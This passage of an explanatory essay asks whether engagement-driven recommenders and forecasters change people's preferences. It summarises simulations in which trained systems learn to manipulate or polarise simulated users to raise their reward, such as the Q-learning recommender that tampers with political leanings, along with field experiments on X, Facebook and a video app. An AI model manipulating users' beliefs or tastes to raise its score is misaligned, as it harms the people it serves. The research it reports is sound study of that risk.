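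In an invented example, a town reads the machine's forecast of whether its bank will fail this month. Let p be the published probability of failure, and let f(p) be the true probability once customers have read the forecast. The forecast is correct only if f(p) = p. A value of p that meets this condition is called a fixed point, and there may be several. If the machine publishes 5%, few people withdraw their savings and the true chance is 5%. If it publishes 50%, enough people panic to make the true chance 50%. If it publishes 99%, there is a run on the bank and it almost certainly fails.

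All three forecasts give the correct probability, but their average errors differ. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it survives). For a correct forecast p, the average error is p(1 − p), or 0.0475, 0.25 and 0.0099 for the three forecasts. The machine gets the lowest error by ruining the bank, although its training objective doesn't refer to banks. One character in the parable recalls Orwell's image of tyranny and reflects that "a boot stamping on a face forever is a nice reliable outcome".

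Readers disagreed about whether a predictor would drift this way on its own. One argued that it would treat itself as another object in the world and have no reason to seek out self-fulfilling forecasts. Demski himself imagined a man who often asks the machine what he is about to do and then does it. His behaviour becomes slightly more regular, the machine learns the regular parts best, and the next round of forecasts makes him more regular still. The man and the machine reach a fixed point together, though nothing in the process searches for one. Another reader agreed that the problem would probably not arise in a model trained only on data it could not affect and then frozen. Recommender systems differ because they train on people's responses to what they showed them.

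The parable has no schemer until its last part, where the new narrator is a cluster of connections inside the machine that "thinks strategically", and the bank example does not depend on this schemer.

| Story | Target | How people change | Who could have stopped it | Schemer, or only optimisation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahmi | Never disclosed | Genes, through air and radiation | Anyone with an independent gene reader and a public | Schemer, which falsifies the evidence |
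| Huxley | Stability and steady consumption | Growth in bottles, shocks, drugs | The ten World Controllers | Human planners, acting openly |
| Williamson | Safety and happiness | Bans on risk, then brain surgery | Sledge, at the design stage | Only optimisation, by very capable machines |
| Anderson | Sales | Implanted advertising; fashion for sores | Lawmakers or the companies | Only optimisation |
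| Iceman | Satisfied values, with ponies | Persuasion, uploading, edits to the mind | Hanna, before release | Schemer, within its rules |
| Demski | Accurate forecasts | People act on what they read | The company, by changing the training | Only optimisation, until the last part |

### Are stories evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to starting any discussion of the subject from films and novels, a mistake he calls generalising from fictional evidence. People treat *The Matrix* more like a historical case than a prophecy, as if it had happened once on another planet and might happen again here.

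His main argument is that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a storyteller has to choose one and fill it in, and every added detail makes the story less likely to come true. A plot with ten independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, would come true as written about once in a thousand times. Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely, because detail makes it vivid. Fahmi's exact wavelength, for example, makes the discovery feel like a laboratory result, but the pigments in a real eye absorb light across a broad band, so changing one of them could not block out a single wavelength without affecting nearby ones.

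Fiction also favours events that make good plots. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning, however probable that may be. Fahmi's story has the same bias, because it is about somebody who notices the change. The system in the story estimates that there is almost no chance of this, so in a more likely version the grandson would never ask about the sap.

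An author may find an idea compelling for reasons that have little to do with the future. Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" amid fear of the atomic bomb, but he later traced its emotional force to his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his mother was so afraid of the surroundings that she kept him in a crib for too long. That explains why the humanoids are so suffocating, but it has no bearing on whether anyone will build them.

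Many science fiction writers would accept most of this. Westfahl (2009), a scholar of the genre, notes that they often have to explain that they explore possible futures rather than predict the real one. In McCaffery's *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), however, Williamson recalls arguing in his first published piece that science fiction tests new ideas before scientists get to them, though he concedes that he may have overdone it. He says he begins with an abstract idea, works out its implications, and only then looks for characters and a plot.

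This method suggests that such stories are better defended as tests of whether a scenario is coherent. A writer who has to get from a harmless-looking target to a disaster, one scene at a time, may find that a step is missing. A story can also refute some claims with a single possible case, however improbable. Iceman's Lars is a counterexample to the claim that an AI is safe so long as it never alters anyone without permission. The rule permits what it was meant to prevent, because the AI asking for Lars's permission also controls the conditions under which he gives it.

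The six stories vary in how well they pass this test of coherence. Demski's can be rewritten as an equation and checked without any characters. Anderson's depends on motives that companies already have. Fahmi's is harder to assess because the system's aim is secret. Any change the system made to people could fit that aim, so the story's consistency is not useful evidence that it is coherent.

A similar complaint appears in the debate about AI itself. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answered critics who say that the work of their company, Mechanize, will destroy the world. One reader responded that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. Each side has a point about a different kind of claim. Reasoning, including reasoning in a story, can show that a safeguard could fail, but not how often it will.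 Lars gives in because Iceman wrote both his lines and CelestAI's, and only measurement can show how far a real system could influence a real person.

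## Why would a system that optimises engagement change what people want?

Almost anything people see can change them a little, so recommendations probably do too, at least sometimes. The second of the five claims behind the fear is stronger. It holds that training favours whatever changes in people raise the system's score, even if no engineer planned them. Researchers have examined this claim mainly with small mathematical models and simulated users. They can use these to work out when changing people would raise the score and whether a learning algorithm would learn to do it, but not how easily real people change.

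### Being able to influence people and gaining from it

An app that played songs at random would still change some listeners' tastes, because people grow to like some of what they hear, but no score would depend on those changes. Suppose engineers then train the app to increase the number of songs people finish over a month. If listeners devoted to a single genre finish more songs, the app would score higher by turning people into such listeners. This is an influence incentive, and it exists whether or not the app ever learns to do so.

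*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender's inputs are people and their behaviour, so it may cause this shift by changing who uses it, for instance when inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, or by changing what the same users like. Like Demski's forecaster, a system judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The shift is not always bad, since a device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent the collisions it predicts.

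In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would learn to behave that way given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner does so. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. For example, a model that learns only from the next click gets no information about which users its recommendations drove away. Keeping an incentive hidden can protect people, but engineers who don't know this may remove the protection by changing the training method.

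### Two ways to raise the same score

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, reduced engagement to one line:

engagement at time t = u_t · x_t

Here u_t is a list of numbers that represents the person's preferences at time t, and x_t is a list of the same length representing the item they choose. The dot stands for the multiply-and-add step used to pick Ana's first thousand candidates.

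Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Ana's preferences are (0.6, 0.8), where the first entry is for restoration and the second for languages. The app has good restoration videos, (1, 0), but only dull Spanish lessons, (0, 0.5). A restoration video scores 0.6 and a lesson 0.4. The company could find better lessons, (0, 1), which would score 0.8. Or Ana's tastes could move to (0.8, 0.6), and then the existing restoration videos would score 0.8. The score is the same either way, so it doesn't show whether the lessons improved or Ana's tastes changed.

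Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that platforms are mistaken to infer what people want from what they do, and that this may explain why many people regret the time they spend on platforms. Changing preferences add a further difficulty, because even if Ana's behaviour were perfect evidence of what she wants today, it would not show how she came to want it.

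How people change determines whether a system can increase engagement by moving u. For their simulation, Carroll and colleagues adapted a rule from economics. People drift towards convenient preferences, which are those they expect the coming items to satisfy, but they also give some weight to their present tastes. A feed that shows mostly one kind of video makes it convenient to like that kind. The simulation represented preferences as directions on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. People with preferences around 80 degrees chose less randomly, and those around 270 less randomly still, so a recommender could get more engagement from people whose tastes lay there.

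A policy trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement moved the group's preferences to a single point far from where they started. A myopic policy moved them in the same direction, but less. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Total engagement averaged 7.49 under reinforcement learning and 5.71 under the myopic policy. When the researchers scored the same viewing by people's initial preferences, the totals were −0.08 and 1.99, respectively. Reinforcement learning therefore produced more engagement but gave people almost nothing of what they had originally wanted. These people were simulated, and the researchers had built the more predictable regions into the simulation so that reinforcement learning would have something to exploit. They note that real settings may not have such regions.

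### When later rewards count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out more exactly when influencing a person helps a system meet its objective. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, and one reward function. The paper's Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person may be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's action affects both the next θ and the next state of the world. A cognitive state includes beliefs and moods along with preferences, since a person's feedback usually mixes them.

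The same action can then earn different rewards, depending on which version of the person evaluates it. An engagement-driven recommender takes its reward from whoever the person is at that moment. Over H steps it maximises

R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ₍H−1₎(step H − 1).

In the paper's main example, Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories and would want the system never to show him any. At each step the system can show him some, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he believes, he scores it at 100 each time. Showing him conspiracy theories at all H steps therefore earns a total score of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2). Doing nothing earns 10 a step, a value taken from a mathematically identical example in the appendix.

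| Steps counted (H) | Constant pushing | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Pushing comes out ahead once 100(H − 2) exceeds 10H, which happens at three steps. (Two summary tables in the appendix put the switch earlier, which fits neither these figures nor the main text.)

Bob would return to his old self after a single step without conspiracy theories. But the best policy for three or more steps never undoes the change, because doing nothing scores −100 once he believes the theories. This bears on the third claim behind the fear, that the changes last, because a change that would fade quickly can persist for as long as renewing it raises the system's score.

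The example depends on its numbers and on the assumption that the sceptic's −100 and the believer's 100 are on the same scale and can be added. It also doesn't show whether the influence is wrong. The appendix gives an example with the same structure in which an AI personal trainer nudges a tired woman off her sofa, which many people would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and no way to reverse the change from the first to the second. If the average reward after the change is higher, by any fixed margin, than the best average available without it, then every optimal policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. A one-off loss of reward matters less over a longer horizon because the gain recurs at every step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, since he can change back, but the loss from converting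 him also matters less as the horizon grows.

A reader can work out the best policy for Bob from the numbers given, but a deployed system would have to find it by trial and error from clicks, without directly measuring what anybody believes. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested whether a learning algorithm could do this in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if recommendations can alter people's hidden interests in a way that raises later reward. A system exploits tampering if its trained policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

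In their simulation, a recommender shows each reader 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" reader starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 probability for each of the other two types. Articles from the opposing side make readers keener on their own side. The authors simplified this rule from research on social media users by Christopher Bail and colleagues. The recommender uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

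The simulated recommender settled on a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it tested which way a reader leaned. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing readers mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It could not polarise the centrist reader, so it showed that reader mostly centrist articles.

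Showing the strong-left reader right-wing articles first can increase total clicks. Each one loses 0.3 expected clicks compared with a left-wing article, so seven lose 2.1. If those seven raised the reader's click rate on left-wing articles from 0.4 to 0.75, the highest the simulation allows, six left-wing articles would then make up the loss.

The tampering policy did not earn much more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then kept to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the small difference makes the result more worrying, because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. The alternative still did some harm, since random articles polarise some readers by chance. The experiment used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy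 in a problem this small. The deep-learning versions that companies use have no such guarantee, so they might not find the tampering policy.

Someone could also build such a system deliberately. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained agents with rewards designed to encourage them to manipulate simulated users' politics. Sparr does not present this as proof that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with the methods of the time.

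### Training that was supposed to ignore the future

One apparent remedy is to reward the system only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues used two tests to check whether this hides the incentive from the system. The tests were so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue the incentive if it were revealed.

In one test, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting always gains it half a point in the current round and loses it a full point in the next, so steady cooperation scores 0 a round and steady defection scores −½. A learner trained only on the current reward should defect every time, which is the desired behaviour in this test. If it cooperates, future benefits have influenced training that was meant to exclude them.

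In the other test, a learner forecasts two random numbers that both average 0, so 0 is the best forecast for each. Forecasting above 0.5 for one of them raises the average squared error on that number from 1 to more than 1.25, but makes the other number perfectly predictable in the next round. The learner passes if it keeps forecasting 0.

Ordinary learning methods passed both tests. The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer program adjusts how other programs learn. The outer program trained many learners side by side, regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changed their settings. Each learner still trained only on its current reward. But a learner that had been cooperating was already receiving the benefits when the outer program compared scores, so the outer program copied it. With large populations, the learners often failed the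 tests.

Q-learning failed the dilemma even without meta-learning. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although it was set to give future rewards no weight. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between consecutive actions. A learner that mostly repeats itself tends to cooperate after cooperating and defect after defecting, so it often compares a reward of 0 for cooperating with −½ for defecting. It then credits its current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

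The team then built a toy news site. Each time the recommender put an article at the top, the reader's interest in that topic increased, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Interests and audience would therefore shift under any recommender, so the team tested whether meta-learning made this worse. Over 20 trials, recommenders with meta-learning became accurate sooner. Their audience and their readers' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more in total. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, there was less shift with meta-learning than with ordinary training.

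Companies do something similar by hand. Kuaishou, for example, launched the system whose users came back more often. A version that changed its users in ways that made them return would have had an advantage in such a comparison, even if its model looked only one video ahead. This is an analogy rather than a finding, and a company choosing among a few versions searches much less thoroughly than a program that repeatedly copies its winners. Still, Carroll and colleagues warn in their 2024 paper that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic.

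### Drift without looking ahead

A system can also change people when no later reward enters its training, directly or indirectly. Suppose that Ana's interest in restoration is 0.52 and her interest in Spanish is 0.48, and that each video she watches closes a tenth of the gap between her interest in its topic and 1. A myopic system shows her restoration because that interest is higher, and it keeps doing so because each video raises that interest further. After ten videos, her interest in restoration is 1 − 0.48 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.83, while her interest in Spanish is still 0.48. Each recommendation was the best available at the time. If her starting interests had been reversed, the same system would have raised her interest in Spanish to about 0.83 and left her interest in restoration at 0.48.

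In this feedback loop, a small initial difference in what a person tends to click on determines how their preferences change. People who started with different preferences would become less alike, whereas an incentive to create one profitable kind of user would make them more alike. The loop could also change many people's preferences in the same way if most of them were slightly more inclined to click on one type of content at first.

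Myopic training, which rewards only immediate engagement, can favour influence that a longer horizon would avoid. In a clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a misleading headline raises engagement now but leaves people disillusioned, which lowers engagement later. A system therefore chooses clickbait if it counts only the next step, but not if it counts enough later steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They say a system has an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes the person compared with doing nothing, even as a side effect. The clickbait system has an incentive by that broad definition, but it would not meet Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploiting tampering, which requires a system's choices to depend on its effect on people. It ignores everything after the next click, so it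 would choose the same headline even if nobody ever became disillusioned.

All these routes lead to goal drift, which can affect both the person and the system. Ana's goals drift if she stops wanting to learn Spanish. The system's goals drift when engineers retrain it on her new behaviour, because retraining changes its predictions of what will satisfy her, even if the scoring formula stays the same.

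Bob's case shows how far this second kind of drift can go. Suppose engineers learn a reward function from Bob's evaluations and train a system to maximise it. If they ask him in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. If they ask him after he has become a believer, whether an earlier system or a friend converted him, the system shows him conspiracy theories at every step. It does so even when it considers only the reward from one step, because showing them scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining wouldn't necessarily correct this, since Bob would ask to stay as he is. Like Vashti, he would be judging the system by a standard it had helped to form.

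Never updating the system would cause a different problem. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe someone who becomes interested in politics independently of any recommendation. An outdated model would still not recommend political articles to that person. Engineers would need to distinguish changes like this from those their system caused, but a log of clicks does not record what caused a change.

### Do feeds make people more predictable?

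Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of both papers by Carroll and colleagues, has made the best-known version of the argument. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he writes that an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply offering what people like. He argues that the algorithm moves people towards political extremes because people with extreme views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

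A system that maximises clicks can get more of them from people with one-sided tastes. Imagine one reader who clicks on half of all sports stories and half of all political ones, and another who clicks on 10% of sports stories and 90% of political ones. Shown an even mixture, both click half the time. If the recommender shows only politics, the second reader clicks 90% of the time, but no choice of stories gets the first above 50%. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives the system no clicks.

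Russell's mechanism also requires that people can be changed in this way, that the training or the engineers' choice among trained systems responds to later clicks, and that the effect is strong enough for the system to detect. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do what Russell describes, but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would be lost in noise and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. A recommendation may also just tell people that something exists, as with Netflix titles, rather than change what they want.

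The noise is less of a problem when comparing whole systems than when judging single videos. Kuaishou's live test could detect a difference of less than half a percent in return visits. But return visits are a behaviour, and the test could not show whether anyone's preferences had changed.

Commenters replying to zdgroff offered a simpler explanation for extreme feeds. People click on extreme political content, so the system shows them more of it, and they become more extreme. Training doesn't have to reward this change. The same kind of feedback loop occurs in Ana's case, and it would work in a fully myopic system. Another commenter objected that the algorithm's "intention" doesn't matter if changing people is a good way to score well. But whether training rewards the change still matters for predicting what more capable systems would do. If it does, better optimisation should produce more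 of the change, whereas a side effect could grow or shrink as systems improve.

The two explanations predict different behaviour in at least one situation. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender used the second quarter of its recommendations to show articles that readers seldom clicked, because those articles changed the readers. A system in a plain feedback loop would never give up a likely click to change its readers. One participant in the discussion suggested a test along these lines, in which a recommender chooses between an item that people will probably click and one that they are less likely to click but that polarises those who do. If it consistently chose the polarising item, and engineers could rule out ordinary exploration, that would be evidence for Russell's account.

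The simulations cannot settle this question, because their designers wrote the rules for how people change. Some of these rules conflict. On Krueger and colleagues' toy news site, showing people a topic makes them like it more, whereas in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing people the opposing side makes them like it less relative to their own. Under the toy site's rule, a system that had learned to polarise left-wing readers with right-wing articles would instead make them more interested in those articles. The algorithms exploited the rules they were given, which is good evidence that they can exploit such a rule when one exists, but not evidence about which rule, if any, describes real people.

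zdgroff proposed to find out by giving one group of people a recommender and another group none, then putting both in the same environment and checking whether the first had become more predictable. A difference would show that the recommender had changed people's behaviour, but the experiment would still need some way of telling new preferences from new information.

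## Do real feeds change people, and can the change be undone?

In live-feed experiments, researchers give randomly chosen users a different feed from everyone else's and later compare what the two groups think or do. Three such experiments measured political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram and X, and a fourth measured late-night viewing on a Chinese video app. They bear on the first claim behind the fear, that a system can change people, and the third, that the changes last.

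### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X offered its users two feeds. The "Following" tab listed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The "For you" tab used an algorithm to add posts from other accounts, move some posts up and hide others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, assigned each one at random to a tab, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% of whom said they had kept to their tab always or most of the time.

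Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore split them into four groups, based on the feed they started with and the feed they were assigned. Comparing the two groups that started on the chronological feed shows the effect of turning the algorithm on, and comparing the two that started on the algorithmic feed shows the effect of turning it off.

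| Result after seven weeks (%) | Chronological throughout | Switched to the algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to Republican issues (average) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considers the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Lacks a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

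People who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president. These estimates are imprecise because the comparisons involve only about 1,200 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 4.7-point difference runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, which would take a person from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

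The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how satisfied they were with their lives, or how hostile they were towards the opposing party (affective polarisation). The shift in opinions seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of these shifts in opinion. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one ended up with nearly the same views as people who stayed. This half of the experiment had about 3,800 participants, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the original shift.

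Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the accounts people follow explain the difference. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each tab. News organisations made up 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched to the algorithm then began following more conservative activists, and posts from followed accounts keep appearing on the chronological "Following" tab. The chronological feeds of participants whom the researchers had moved to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had never switched.

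If this is right, the algorithm changed which accounts people follow, and those accounts keep supplying much of the same material after it is switched off. Similarly, deleting the video app would not make Ana forget the restorers whose newsletters she had signed up for.

The experiment does not quite demonstrate this persistence, because none of its four groups switched the algorithm on and later off. The persistence is inferred from two different sets of people. Those who began on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

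In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, Costa asks what a few years might do if seven weeks can shift opinions. The table shows that people who were already using the algorithm before the experiment held views very close to those of people who had used it for only seven weeks. If the effect kept growing, the established users should have been further to the right. This suggests that the shift levels off rather than accumulates, but the evidence is weak because the two groups differ in other ways and X's algorithm had changed over time.

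The experiment also doesn't show that X's algorithm gained anything from changing opinions, which the second claim requires. The posts it selected averaged almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the system promoted whatever was engaging, that engaging political content happened to be conservative in this setting, and that the change in attitudes may be a by-product. Gauthier and colleagues also mention a platform owner's preferences as a possible influence, although an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company.

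### Why did the Meta study find nothing?

The best-known earlier experiment, by contrast, found no significant change in users' political knowledge, polarisation or other main attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, and what they saw changed a great deal. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

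A related experiment in the same project reduced what Facebook users saw from politically like-minded friends, groups and pages by about a third. It found no measurable effect on eight attitudes the researchers specified in advance.

Some critics doubt these results because of Meta's role. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence. Meta also changed Facebook's feed around the time of the experiment, so the comparison group may not have had the usual algorithm. After the change, users saw more news from trustworthy sources relative to untrustworthy ones.

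A third experiment changed the order of posts on X without switching the algorithm off. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepts the "For you" feed before it reaches the screen (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checks each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. A post with at least four counts as hostile. *Science* published the final version in November 2025.

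The researchers tested the extension on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 election campaign. For three days it monitored their feeds without changing them. For the next seven it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unchanged feed. Before and after, participants rated their feelings towards supporters of the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Moving hostile posts down raised these ratings by 2.11 degrees, and adding them lowered the ratings by 2.48 degrees. The researchers estimate that each change equals about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Participants who saw more hostile posts also reported more anger and sadness while scrolling, but the effect on emotions had gone by the final survey. Because that survey took place the day after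 the experiment ended, nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

The three results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments tested different changes. Facebook's feed is algorithmic by default, so the Meta study measured the effect of taking the algorithm away from people who already had it. The X experiment included the same test and also found no effect, but it added the opposite test, giving the algorithm to people who did not yet have it. If the algorithm influences people mostly early on, by changing whom they follow, both studies would find no effect from switching it off, however strong its influence had been.

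Facebook and X also differ in how much politics they show. In Piccardi and colleagues' study of X, about a third of the posts participants saw before the intervention concerned politics or social issues, though the researchers had excluded people whose feeds contained hardly any. On Facebook in late 2020, posts linking to political news made up only 3.9% of what US adults saw, so even a large change in that share may affect opinions very little.

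In the two experiments on X, re-ranking the feed changed affective polarisation but switching between tabs did not, probably because they altered different things. The re-ranking by Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts and removed 91% of them from view. Switching tabs replaces news with posts from activists, adds entertainment and changes much else, and some of these changes may cancel out. Something similar may have happened on Facebook, where the chronological feed was more civil but less trustworthy.

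This reconciliation is plausible but has not yet been tested on Facebook. If it is correct, people who had never used Facebook's algorithm would change their opinions when it was switched on. Gauthier and colleagues call for experiments of this kind on other platforms.

### The campaign that kept people awake

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips of under thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform wanted to show concern for its users' wellbeing and to study how its recommender would respond. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the results in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

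For about a week, a random 10% of users became eligible for a boost. When one of them opened the app between one and five in the morning, the system added a small constant to the score of every reminder clip:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

A boosted clip still had to outrank other videos to appear, and the boost stopped for each user after one reminder. About 18% of eligible users and 2% of the others received a reminder. The researchers then compared 100,000 users from each group.

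Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group eligible for the boost, and total use rose by 2.18%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign before the difference disappeared. The weekly estimate of the effect on late-night use fell from 13.8% during the campaign to 3.6% eight weeks later, roughly a quarter of its original size. People who never opened the app at night showed no effect, as expected if the boost worked as designed.

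Luo and colleagues explain this with a model of a system that has stopped learning about one of its users' tastes. Let θ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of celebrity clips that would suit a user best, and let λ be the share that the feed contains. The quality of the match is

A = 1 − (θ − λ)²,

which is highest when λ equals θ. People watch more when the match is better. The system does not know θ, so it sets λ to its current estimate, m₀.

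Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's θ is 0.5 but the system's estimate is 0.2. Her match is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Because she sees few celebrity clips, the log contains little evidence about how she responds to them, and an ordinary week's data gets a weight of only one-fifth when the system revises its estimate:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26

In the model, changing the policy has a cost, such as the expense of retraining. The system therefore changes λ only if its estimate has moved by more than a threshold, say 0.1. Here the estimate has moved by 0.06, so λ stays at 0.2. Revisions too small to change the policy fall in what the researchers call the inaction zone. The system has underestimated Ana's interest, and its own choices keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake.

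Now the campaign raises λ to 0.3. Ana's match improves at once to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so she watches more, even though the clips are telling her to stop. She also generates better evidence. Suppose that the week's data now gets a weight of one-half:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

The estimate has moved by 0.15, which is past the threshold. When the campaign's boost ends, the system sets λ to 0.35 instead of returning it to 0.2. Ana's match is now about 0.98, better than before or during the campaign, and she stays up later than she used to.

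Some of the evidence fits this account. The mix of videos in the feed changed for weeks after the boost ended, and the kinds of content that gained most tended to be those celebrity fans were already receiving. Games, anime and sports gained, for instance, while books and news declined. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted ranking system did not control, stayed the same.

Other details fit less well. In the comparison group, the average user already received about eight celebrity videos a day, so it is unclear why the system would learn so much from one more. After the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed rose by only 0.6% of its former level, while that of games rose by 3.9%. The estimates follow the model's prediction that changes would be largest among users whose taste for celebrities the system had only partly learned, but the differences between groups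 are not statistically significant. The model also covers just three periods, so it doesn't show whether many small revisions would eventually have added up to the same correction without a campaign.

Luo and colleagues describe the effects as unusually large. Among users who saw a reminder only because they were eligible for the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93%, even though the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the app serves a typical user in a day. The random assignment makes it likely that the campaign increased viewing, but it gives less support to the proposed explanation, because the researchers inferred the system's learning from changes in the feed and did not observe the updates directly.

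### Discovering a taste or creating one

A more basic objection to treating this as evidence that feeds change people is that θ never changes in the model. Ana liked celebrity clips all along, and the campaign helped the system detect this. Luo and colleagues describe the result as discovering existing preferences and matching users with content better. On that reading, the effect is similar to that of Netflix's recommendations, which may raise viewing by telling people that a film exists.

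The objection is correct that the experiment does not show a preference shift. However, the model's fit to the data does not show that tastes stayed fixed, because the model assumes they did. After the campaign, users became more likely to watch the videos they received in almost every category. The researchers attribute this mainly to better choices of videos within each category. If the clips had worked like advertisements, the increase would have been larger for content related to celebrities, and it was not. The researchers could not rule out that users had grown more willing to watch. Someone who watches videos at two in the morning for a week might also form a habit that no longer depends on which videos appear.

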